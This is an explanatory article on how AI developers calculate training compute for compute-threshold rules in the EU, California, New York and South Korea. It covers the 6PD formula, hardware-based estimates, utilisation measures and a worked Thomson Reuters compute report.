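# Measuring and Verifying Training Compute for Regulatory Reporting

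## What training compute is and which laws ask for it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence model. Since 2023, governments in the European Union, the United States and South Korea have used this number in AI rules. When a model's training compute passes a fixed level, called a compute threshold, its developer takes on duties such as assessing risks, reporting incidents or publishing safety information. Officials cannot read the number from a finished model, so the developer has to reconstruct it, either from the model's size and the data it processed or from the chips used to train it. The result depends on the method and on which activities the developer includes.

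### How training uses computation

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. Small language models have around a billion parameters, and the largest have hundreds of times as many or more. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

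Training repeats one cycle many times. In the forward pass, the model processes a sequence of tokens layer by layer and predicts the next one. Software compares the prediction with the actual next token and measures the error. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. The training software then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Using a finished model requires only forward passes.

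Most developers train models in stages. Pre-training comes first and builds the model's general abilities from a huge body of text or other data. Post-training covers what the developer does afterwards, including fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers or sequences of actions, called rollouts. A program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Producing a rollout takes many forward passes that don't change any parameters by themselves, which is one reason two careful developers can arrive at different compute totals for similar work.

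Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Forward and backward passes consist almost entirely of these operations. A FLOP count is the total number of operations, while FLOP/s is the number performed per second. People can easily confuse the two because both are called "computing power" in ordinary speech, and some rules use both.

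A worked example in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, as 989 trillion FLOP per second. A single H100 running continuously at that speed would need about 320 years to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's main threshold. Developers reach it in weeks or months by running thousands of chips at once. The operation count is the same whether a thousand chips run for ten months or ten thousand run for one, if they do the same arithmetic.

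### Why legislators chose compute

The laws target what models can do, but capabilities are hard to define. The European Commission concluded that it could not precisely list the abilities that make a model general-purpose, so it settled on compute instead. Larger models trained on more data tend to be more capable, and compute is typically proportional to model size multiplied by the number of training examples, so one compute threshold can replace separate thresholds for size and data. Developers can also estimate compute before training begins. According to Recital 112 of the EU's AI Act, training takes considerable planning, including allocating computing resources upfront, so a provider can know in advance whether a model will exceed the threshold.

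Compute also tracks cost, since chip time is much of what a developer pays for. A high threshold therefore leaves out universities and small firms without a special exemption. The first version of New York's RAISE Act paired a threshold of 10^26 operations with a second test, compute costs above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that large training runs need power-hungry facilities that outsiders can detect, and that governments can restrict access to the chips. Algorithms and datasets can't be detected or restricted in these ways.

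The Commission itself calls training compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities. Ansari (2026) criticizes it more sharply in *Beyond Training*, arguing that developers increasingly improve a model's results after training, by letting it reason for longer or sampling many answers. Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one go might require only 10^24 in one that uses more compute on each question. These figures are illustrative and do not come from an experiment, but the direction is plausible, and a threshold on training compute would miss the second model. Ansari still regards such thresholds as a useful first screen. That seems right, because they pick out models for closer attention but do not establish how dangerous any one of them is.

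### The European Union: two figures with different jobs

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Two compute figures matter when applying that chapter, but only one of them is in the Act.

Under Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative computation. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model that has them is classed as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. Its provider (the company that develops the model and puts it on the market) must then evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

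Under Article 52(2), a provider may try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but the provider bears the burden of proof and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission may also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, using the criteria in Annex XIII. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the first of these, which are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, and training compute.

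Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, explains what "cumulative" covers. The count includes compute for any activity or method meant to make the model more capable before deployment. The recital's examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Because the definition depends on an activity's purpose, it leaves a good deal to interpretation.

Crossing the threshold triggers a reporting duty. Article 52(1), in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, requires the provider to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate their cumulative compute before the large pre-training run starts and to notify within two weeks if the estimate passes 10^25 FLOP, so the first figure the Commission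 receives may be a forecast. A provider whose estimate falls short must keep tracking its actual and expected compute use throughout the model's life. The notification should give the compute in FLOP to two significant figures (e.g. 2.3 × 10^25) and explain how the provider estimated it, including any approximations.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give the other figure, 10^23 FLOP, which helps determine whether a model is general-purpose at all. The indicative criterion is that the model's training compute exceeds this figure and that the model can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. For this criterion, the provider counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, which is a narrower quantity than cumulative training compute.

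The Commission had first proposed 10^22, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes, and raised the figure after a public consultation. According to the guidelines, it did so because the reference models below 10^23 were research models from academic groups and non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. The final reference set has eight unnamed models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters and estimated compute of 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

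This criterion has exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, while an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP may be. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

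Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to draw up technical documentation, keep it up to date and give it to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. Annex XI lists what the documentation must contain, including the computational resources used to train the model, such as the number of floating-point operations. A provider whose model was trained with well below 10^25 operations may therefore still have to keep a compute figure on file, but only has to share it on request. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from this documentation under certain conditions, unless the model has systemic risk.

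### Whether the EU rules have changed

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 but left the 10^25 threshold unchanged. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and its main effect for most businesses is to postpone duties on high-risk AI systems, a separate part of the Act. The European Commission's *Article 51* page marks passages that the omnibus added or altered, and the 10^25 presumption has no such mark. The page still links to the July 2025 guidelines.

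The Commission has been under pressure to update the threshold. Article 51(3) provides for it to do so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, for the regulatory news service MLex, that France and Germany had been pushing for a higher figure by mid-2025. In February 2026, an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, the Commission still had not committed to an update, and Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months.

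In December 2024, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* presented the threshold as a way to capture the most advanced models, which then came from a handful of companies. A fixed threshold captures more models as training compute grows. Ansari cites an estimate that the training compute of frontier systems doubles about every six months, which means it grows tenfold in roughly twenty months. The 2025 study by Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla for the Commission's Joint Research Centre recommended raising the threshold to 10^26.

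Europe has no harmonised standard for counting training compute. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. The guidelines remain the most detailed official instructions for providers in Europe.

### California and New York: a definition without a filing

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025 and took effect at the start of 2026, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (a broadly trained, adaptable model) trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. It therefore counts arithmetic on whole numbers, whereas the EU article mentions only floating-point operations. The total must include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the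 developer applies to a preceding foundation model. The law expressly includes reinforcement learning, which recital 111 does not name, but does not mention synthetic data generation, which recital 111 does name.

A company is a frontier developer if it has trained a frontier model or started to, counting both the compute it has used and the compute it intends to use. Frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model. Those whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

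The statute does not require developers to include a compute figure in these reports. The reports must cover items such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and larger companies must also summarize their risk assessments. A developer still has to know whether it has passed 10^26, since its duties depend on the answer.

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's definition almost word for word and drops the $100 million cost test. The governor signed the original law on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

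New York does add one filing, a disclosure statement that large frontier developers must submit to a new office in the Department of Financial Services and renew every two years. The law lists names, addresses, owners and contact persons as required contents, but again no compute figure. The statement must also include any other information the office requires, so the office could presumably ask for a compute figure.

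Both statutes could face federal challenges. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider obstacles to a light national standard. The order cannot by itself repeal a state statute.

### South Korea and the revoked American order

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It places safety duties on operators of AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches a threshold set by presidential decree. The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and adds further conditions. These operators must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life and submit the results to the science ministry.

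The figure of 10^26 comes from US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The order also set a hardware threshold, expressed as a rate. According to Ansari, the reporting rules covered computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second. The order's revocation in January 2025 ended the only general US requirement to report large training runs to the federal government. California's legislators kept the number and the phrase "integer or floating-point operations" but dropped that reporting requirement.

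| Rule | Threshold | What counts toward it | Who works out the figure, and who receives it | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | More than 10^25 FLOP | Activities meant to enhance capabilities before deployment | Provider; notifies the Commission | In force, unchanged |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose indicator | More than 10^23 FLOP, plus language, image or video generation | Compute directly contributing to parameter updates | Provider; keeps it on file for authorities | In use, non-binding |
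| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | Developer; no filing of the figure | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Same as California | Developer; figure not among the listed contents of the filing | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act and decree | 10^26 FLOP, plus further conditions | Cumulative training compute | Operator; submits results of safety measures to the science ministry | In force |
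| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | Compute used in training | Developer; reported to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model. The Legislature told it to consider, among other factors, whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered. Ansari compared the EU's rules, the American order and the United Kingdom's voluntary arrangements, and found that all rely on self-reported compute and none has an independent technical means of checking it. The European Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026, including the power to demand information, but the process still starts with the developer's own calculation.

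## Estimating compute from the model's architecture

A developer who knows how large a model is and how much data it will process can estimate its training compute with one multiplication:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derived the formula for transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. The European Commission's guidelines offer it for "some dense large language models". A dense model uses every parameter to process every token.

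### Where the six comes from

Most of a transformer's parameters are entries in matrices, and the model processes a token by multiplying the values that represent it by one matrix after another. For each parameter, the chip does two operations: it multiplies an incoming value by the parameter and adds the product to a running total. A forward pass through a model with P parameters therefore takes about 2P operations per token.

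Chips often multiply and add in one instruction, called a fused multiply-add. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the research group fills in its database of AI models, counts this instruction as two operations because chip makers usually state peak speed that way. A developer who counted it as one would report half as much compute.

The backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass because it makes two calculations for each parameter, which Farhadi and Pratt (2026) list in a University of Washington lecture. One finds the parameter's effect on the error. The other finds the incoming value's effect on the error, which the previous layer needs for its own calculations. Each takes one multiplication and one addition, so the backward pass takes about 4P operations per token, and the two passes together take about 6P.

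Adjusting the parameters takes some arithmetic too, but only once per batch, the group of tokens that the model processes between adjustments. Kaplan and colleagues mostly used batches of about half a million tokens, so the adjustments added negligible compute per token. They matter when batches are very small, and in that case Epoch AI puts the backward pass at three times the compute of the forward pass.

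The guidelines apply the formula to six of their eight reference models. Model A has 3.8 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

The larger model's training compute is below the EU's indicator of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models. Model C is smaller, with only 600 million parameters, but it exceeds the indicator at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because it processed 36 trillion tokens during training.

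D is the number of tokens processed, which can be far more than the number in the dataset. Model G has 2.6 billion parameters and a dataset of 61 billion tokens, but its developer trained on the dataset 164 times. The European Commission therefore uses about 10 trillion tokens and gets 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Counting the dataset once would give less than 10^21 FLOP.

The formula works equally well with planned values of P and D, so a provider can use it before training starts. The result does not depend on utilisation, meaning how efficiently the chips run. Reinforcement learning needs its own formulas because of its rollouts.

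### Which parameters to count

Researchers have defined P in different ways. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. Looking up an embedding takes almost no arithmetic, yet the embeddings add to the parameter count. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out, whereas the 2022 Chinchilla study counted all parameters. The guidelines use the total parameter count.

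Whether to count embedding parameters matters a great deal for tiny models. One of the smallest models Kaplan and colleagues trained had two layers and a width of 128, meaning that 128 values represent each token inside the model. Its embedding table had about 6.4 million entries, while the rest of the model had only about 400,000 parameters. In a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, the table adds around 5% to the parameter count. Leaving embeddings out altogether misses some arithmetic, because the model scores every token in its vocabulary at the end of each forward pass. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that ignoring embeddings can bias estimates for small models. For models trained with anywhere near 10^25 FLOP, the difference should be minor.

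Mixture-of-experts models need a much larger correction. In these models, part of each layer consists of separate subnetworks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The parameters a token uses are called active parameters. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, uses only active parameters for P. The guidelines define P as total parameters only for dense models. For other models, their more general rule is to multiply the number of passes by the operations in a full pass, which also leads to counting only active parameters.

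Suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, on 20 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10^24 FLOP with active parameters, which is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold, but 1.2 × 10^26 with total parameters, which is above both the EU's threshold and California's. An outsider who knows only the total size could therefore wrongly conclude that the model exceeds both.

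Developers sometimes freeze part of a model, leaving those parameters unchanged while training the rest, for example to add image understanding to an existing language model. A frozen parameter requires four operations per token instead of six, because the software skips calculating how to adjust it. Erben and colleagues express this as (2 × active parameters + 4 × total parameters) × D, where "active" here has to mean the parameters still being trained. If a developer freezes 90 billion parameters of a 100-billion-parameter model, the number of operations per token falls from 600 billion to 420 billion.

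Four operations is an upper limit for frozen parameters. If the frozen layers all come before the layers being trained, the backward pass can stop before it reaches them, and their parameters require only the two operations of the forward pass. The developer therefore has to know both the number and position of the frozen parameters.

A finer kind of sparsity sets individual parameters to zero. In Nvidia's 2:4 pattern, two parameters in each block of four are zero, and suitable chips can skip them. Erben and colleagues count only operations on non-zero parameters, which halves P. This makes sense when the chips skip the zeros, since hardware that multiplies by zero still performs the full number of operations.

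### Long contexts and the attention term

In a step called attention, a transformer compares each token with other tokens in its context, the stretch of text it processes together. These comparisons involve no parameters of their own, so 6PD misses them. Kaplan and colleagues estimate their cost in the forward pass at 2 × layers × context length × width operations per token. Including the backward pass triples this:

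attention term ≈ 6 × layers × context length × width, per token

A standard transformer has about P = 12 × layers × width² parameters, so the attention term divided by 6P is the context length divided by 12 times the width. Kaplan and colleagues left the term out because their models' width was much greater than a twelfth of the context length.

For a model with a width of 16,384, attention adds about 4% to the formula's result with 8,000-token contexts and about 67% with 131,000-token contexts. For a model with a width of 4,096, attention at the longer context length would take more than two and a half times as many operations as everything else combined.

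The guidelines also allow a provider to ignore this term if the model is large enough, but the condition appears to contain a mistake. A footnote treats a model as large enough if its number of parameters is "significantly larger than one twelfth" of the context length, whereas Kaplan and colleagues use the model's width. For a context of 131,000 tokens, a twelfth is about 11,000, and every language model of practical interest has more parameters than that, so the condition as written excludes none of them. A provider that trains on long documents should use the width instead.

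Published versions of the attention term also differ. The layer-by-layer table in Epoch AI's documentation gives a value twice as large as Kaplan and colleagues do, probably because a left-to-right language model compares each token only with earlier ones, which on average make up half the context. The difference hardly matters for short contexts but could matter a lot for long ones.

Erben and colleagues checked the simple formula against a detailed calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. Most of the training used examples of about 8,000 tokens, and about 5% used examples of 131,000 tokens. With that mix, the attention term would add roughly 7% for a model with a width of 16,384, so it could account for the whole gap.

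Erben and colleagues conclude that developers can usually use 6PD for each training phase, and switch to a detailed calculation when a hardware-based estimate differs significantly from the result. They acknowledge that training mainly on sequences longer than 100,000 tokens would need a more detailed formula. Their conclusion is reasonable for models like Llama, but these are dense and trained mostly on short examples, which is about the easiest case for 6PD.

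### Very low-bit arithmetic and the BitNet factor

Most developers train with numbers stored in 16 or 8 bits. *BitNet* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) instead introduces a transformer in which most of the weights are +1 or −1. Multiplying a number by such a weight only keeps or flips its sign, so a chip can replace nearly all the multiplications with additions and subtractions.

Erben and colleagues suggest that for large models of this kind the factor in the formula could fall from 6 to as little as 0.16. They base this on energy estimates for matrix multiplication at 30 billion parameters, where an ordinary 16-bit transformer uses 7.66 units and BitNet uses 0.20. The ratio is about 38, and 6 divided by 38 is roughly 0.16.

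That calculation treats a saving in energy as a saving in operations. An ordinary transformer needs m × n × p multiplications, and almost as many additions, to multiply an m × n matrix by an n × p matrix. According to Wang and colleagues' equations, BitNet reduces the multiplications to m × p + m × n, a tiny fraction of the original number, but keeps all the additions. The operation count therefore falls by about half.

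Most of the remaining saving comes from using less energy for each addition. In the energy model that Wang and colleagues used, adding two 8-bit integers takes 0.007 picojoules on a chip made with a 7-nanometre process. Adding two 16-bit floating-point numbers takes 0.16 picojoules, about 23 times as much energy for the same number of operations.

The energy estimates are also for running a model, while the law concerns training. During training, Wang and colleagues keep the gradients, which the backward pass computes, in high precision, along with a copy of the weights that accumulates the small adjustments. The *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025) likewise describes the release of separate 16-bit weights for training and packed low-bit weights for inference, for a later model with 2 billion parameters. If the forward pass drops from two operations per parameter to one and the backward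 pass still takes four, the factor is about 5. It might be 4 if the hardware also avoids multiplications when it passes errors back through the +1 and −1 weights. It stays at 6 on chips that still use ordinary matrix multiplication.

A factor based on energy would also change with the chip. The table below gives the same calculation, comparing BitNet with a 16-bit transformer, for the other model sizes and the older manufacturing process that Wang and colleagues considered.

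| Model size | Implied factor, 7-nanometre chip | Implied factor, 45-nanometre chip |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion parameters | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 13 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 30 billion parameters | 0.16 | 0.19 |

*The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024) estimates that matrix multiplications in a successor, BitNet b1.58, use 71.4 times less arithmetic energy, which would imply an even lower factor of about 0.08. But energy savings are a poor basis for this factor because they depend on how the chip was made, while the number of operations in a training run does not.

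The European Commission tells providers in its guidelines to count all operations equally, whatever their floating-point precision. Erben and colleagues recommend the same in their annex, and even in their discussion of BitNet they advise developers to count the operations actually performed. Using 0.16 would contradict this advice and let a developer do about 37 times as much training before reaching a threshold.

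Low-bit models raise the legal question of whether integer operations count toward compute thresholds. Wang and colleagues observe that FLOP counts do not suit 1-bit models, because integer arithmetic makes up most of their computation. Integer additions count toward California's threshold, but the EU guidelines' rule on precision doesn't settle whether they count toward the EU's. If they do, BitNet's factor is between 4 and 6.

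### Counting by software and what developers must disclose

Developers can also use software to count these operations. PyTorch, a widely used library for building and training models, includes a tool that adds up the operations in matrix multiplications and attention as a program runs. Microsoft's DeepSpeed library has a similar tool. A developer can measure one typical training step and multiply by the number of steps, which accounts for inactive experts and frozen layers without a special formula. The tools can miss operations in custom code, and they may include recomputation, which the guidelines allow providers to leave out.

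For someone else to check an architecture-based estimate, the developer has to disclose at least the active parameters and the number of training tokens for each phase. Erben and colleagues would have developers keep more detailed records too, including:

- diagrams showing how data moves through the training phases
- the model's architecture and which parameters it uses when
- the lengths of the training sequences
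- a formula for each phase, linked to the documents that support it

Few leading developers publish this information. Erben and colleagues observed in 2025 that, among companies building reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. They based much of their guidance on limited data and informal conversations with AI company employees.

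Developers have commercial reasons to keep parameter and token counts secret. From the number of active parameters, a competitor can estimate roughly how much computation each generated token requires, and therefore something about the developer's costs. From the token count, a competitor can see how the developer balanced model size against data. The compute total is much less revealing, since 10^25 FLOP could mean 100 billion parameters and about 17 trillion tokens, or 400 billion parameters and about 4 trillion tokens. A developer can therefore publish the total and keep both inputs secret, but then outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

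## Estimating compute from the hardware used

A developer can also estimate training compute from the chips that did the work, without starting from the model's size or the amount of data. The European Commission gives this formula in its guidelines:

C = N · L · H · U

N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, and H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s. U is utilisation, the average share of that peak that the chips achieved.

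### Where the four numbers come from

The number of chips, N, and the length of the training run, L, come from the scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs and records when each job starts and stops. The estimate uses only the product of N and L, so a total of chip-hours is enough.

H comes from the chip maker's data sheet. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Nvidia, shows how to derive it for the H100. The chip has 132 processing units, each of which can do 4,096 operations on 16-bit numbers per clock cycle, and its clock reaches 1.83 billion cycles per second for this work. Multiplying these three numbers gives 989 trillion FLOP/s. Real training always falls short of this figure, which assumes that every unit is busy in every cycle at top clock speed.

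Developers usually calculate U from measured throughput. They multiply tokens processed per second by operations per token, then divide by the combined peak speed of all the chips.

If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results. Suppose a company trains on 8,000 H100s for 30 days and then on 16,000 for another 20 days, at 40% utilisation throughout. The first period comes to 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP and the second to 1.09 × 10^25, for a total of 1.9 × 10^25. For a mixture of chip types, the European Commission uses an average peak speed weighted by the number of chips of each type. This average works if all the chips ran for the same time at the same utilisation. Otherwise it is safer to calculate each type separately.

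The guidelines use this method for Model B, an image generator with a billion parameters. Its model card reports 200,000 hours on A100 chips, and the European Commission assumes a peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s and 50% utilisation:

(200,000 × 3,600) × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP

This estimate is just above the 10^23 indicator for general-purpose models, but Model B would fall below it if the assumed utilisation were less than about 46%.

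### Choosing the peak speed

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format and roughly doubles when the number of bits is halved, as these figures from Pedersen and colleagues show. The GB200 entries, except the 16-bit one, are calculated from the theoretical ratios Pedersen and colleagues give.

| Number format | H100 peak, trillion FLOP/s | GB200 peak, trillion FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| TF32 (a reduced 32-bit format) | 495 | 1,250 |
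| 16-bit | 989 | 2,500 |
| 8-bit | 1,978 | 5,000 |
| 4-bit | not supported | 10,000 |

The EU guidelines and the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, count all operations equally, whatever their precision. A developer who trained in 8-bit numbers but estimated compute from the hardware's peak 16-bit speed could therefore report half the true figure.

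The peak throughput (H) and utilisation (U) have to refer to the same number format. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) describes training with 4-bit numbers but expresses utilisation as a share of the 16-bit peak, which makes runs in different formats easier to compare. On a GB200, 1,000 trillion FLOP/s is 40% of the 16-bit peak or 10% of the 4-bit peak. Either percentage gives the right answer when multiplied by its own peak, but multiplying the 4-bit peak by 40% gives an estimate four times too high.

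Some peak speeds on Nvidia's data sheets are for "sparse" arithmetic, which skips zeros. Ordinary dense arithmetic runs at half that speed. *Format-Aware Fusion* starts from Nvidia's figure of 360 quadrillion FLOP/s for a system of 72 GB200 chips, divides by 72, and then divides by two to get the dense peak of 2,500 trillion FLOP/s per chip. If an estimate with an assumed utilisation used the sparse figure instead, it would be twice as high.

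Many training runs mix number formats. Erben and colleagues say that developers can usually ignore the small amount of 32-bit arithmetic and use the format of the matrix multiplications. The choice is harder when one chip works on several models in different formats, for example training one in 16-bit while another generates text in 8-bit, because the utilisation log doesn't show how the chip divided its time. For such cases, they recommend the chip's peak speed for the smallest format in use. They accept that this may overestimate compute, because an overestimate is less likely than an underestimate to let a model escape scrutiny.

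Pedersen and colleagues use a more exact method for a run that mixed 16-, 8- and 4-bit arithmetic. They calculate an effective peak by dividing the total operations by the time those operations would take if each format ran at its own peak. If an H100 does half its operations in 16-bit and half in 8-bit, the effective peak is about 1,319 trillion FLOP/s. The conservative rule would use 1,978 trillion, 50% more. But the exact method requires knowing how many operations used each format, which a developer would normally get from the model's architecture.

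The run also shows why an assumed utilisation is risky here. It used 6,144 GB200 chips, and engineers sometimes switched it to 16-bit arithmetic while debugging. The chips did roughly the same number of operations per second either way, but their peak rate was lower in 16-bit, so utilisation rose. Assuming a constant utilisation would have given different compute estimates for periods with about the same throughput.

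### What utilisation means

The European Commission asks for the average percentage of "GPU utilisation" but doesn't define it. Engineers already use that phrase for a measure other than the share of peak FLOP/s. Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide*, which documents the company's chip-monitoring software, defines GPU utilisation as the percentage of time during which at least one program was running on the chip. A chip can score close to 100% while it spends most of its time waiting for data. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) also notes that when memory is the bottleneck, this measure can stay high while the share of peak FLOP/s drops.

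The formula requires the share of peak FLOP/s that the chips achieve during training. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) counts only the operations required for the model's forward and backward passes. Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) counts all operations the chips execute, including those they repeat to save memory.

Erben and colleagues put typical MFU for language models at 20% to 60%. Pedersen and colleagues found an average of 25% across 608 training jobs by a research group at Nvidia, and they describe 35% to 50% as healthy. The 50% that the European Commission assumed for Model B looks optimistic next to these figures. With an MFU of 25%, the estimate would be 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP.

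Using MFU also makes the hardware-based estimate depend on the model's architecture. To compute MFU, a developer multiplies tokens per second by the operations each token should require, which is about 6P for a dense model, and divides by the chips' combined peak throughput. Multiplying MFU by N, L and H cancels the chip numbers and gives 6PD again, so any mistake in the operation count carries over into the estimate.

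In one of the Nvidia jobs, which trained a mixture-of-experts model on 288 chips, the training software overcounted operations about threefold. It calculated operations as if the experts worked on much longer lists of numbers than they did. The reported MFU was 54%, but the correct count gives 18%. Counters built into the chips measured utilisation of 26%.

Counters on the chip record how often the units for matrix multiplication are active, and Pedersen and colleagues combine this with the clock speed to estimate utilisation. This requires no knowledge of the model, so it can support an independent estimate. But the counters include all the work on those units, so the result is closer to hardware FLOPs utilisation (HFU) than to model FLOPs utilisation (MFU). That work includes operations on padding, the zeros that software adds to fit matrices to the chip. For large matrices with convenient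 dimensions, padding adds 2% to 3% on average.

### How much recomputation adds

During the forward pass, each layer produces intermediate results called activations, which the backward pass needs. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recompute them during the backward pass, a technique called gradient checkpointing.

Full recomputation repeats the whole forward pass, which takes about 2PD operations. The hardware then performs about 8PD operations instead of 6PD, so HFU is a third higher than MFU. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 14 trillion training tokens, the total rises from 8.4 × 10^24 to 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP, crossing the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25.

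The Frontier Model Forum recommends leaving out the operations used to recompute activations, since they save memory but don't improve the model's capabilities. The EU guidelines also let providers exclude them. A provider that estimates compute from hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) can multiply the estimate by three quarters if it recomputed all activations. If it recomputed only some, the correction is smaller, and the provider has to work out which operations the chips repeated.

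### A real report in the EU format

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker et al., 2026) applies the EU's hardware formula to models that Thomson Reuters developed for legal, tax and news work. The larger model, Thomson-1.0-Large, builds on Qwen3.5-397B, an openly available mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters. All the training ran on Nvidia B200 chips, which each have a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s.

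| Stage | Chips | Duration | Utilisation | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | 128 | 11.8 days | 85% | 2.50 × 10^23 |
| Preference training, stage 1 | 64 | 6.2 hours | 66% | 2.13 × 10^21 |
| Preference training, stage 2 | 64 | 9.5 hours | 66% | 3.25 × 10^21 |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 1 | 208 | 2.7 days | 35% | 3.76 × 10^22 |
| Judge models, stage 1 | 32 | 2.7 days | 35% | 5.80 × 10^21 |
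| Reinforcement learning, stage 2 | 224 | 5.7 days | 56% | 1.40 × 10^23 |
| Judge models, stage 2 | 32 | 5.7 days | 56% | 2.00 × 10^22 |
| Total | | | | 4.60 × 10^23 |

Preference training teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers. The judge models score answers during reinforcement learning, and Chen and colleagues list the chips used for these models separately. The total covers only the company's additional training, not the compute used to train Qwen. The same calculation gives 1.63 × 10^23 FLOP for the smaller model, Thomson-1.0-Small.

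Chen and colleagues give the durations to the second, which suggests they come from job records. The peak speed is the standard figure for the chip. The team measured utilisation while training the small model and applied the results to the large one. The judge chips have the same utilisation as the training chips beside them, although they did different work.

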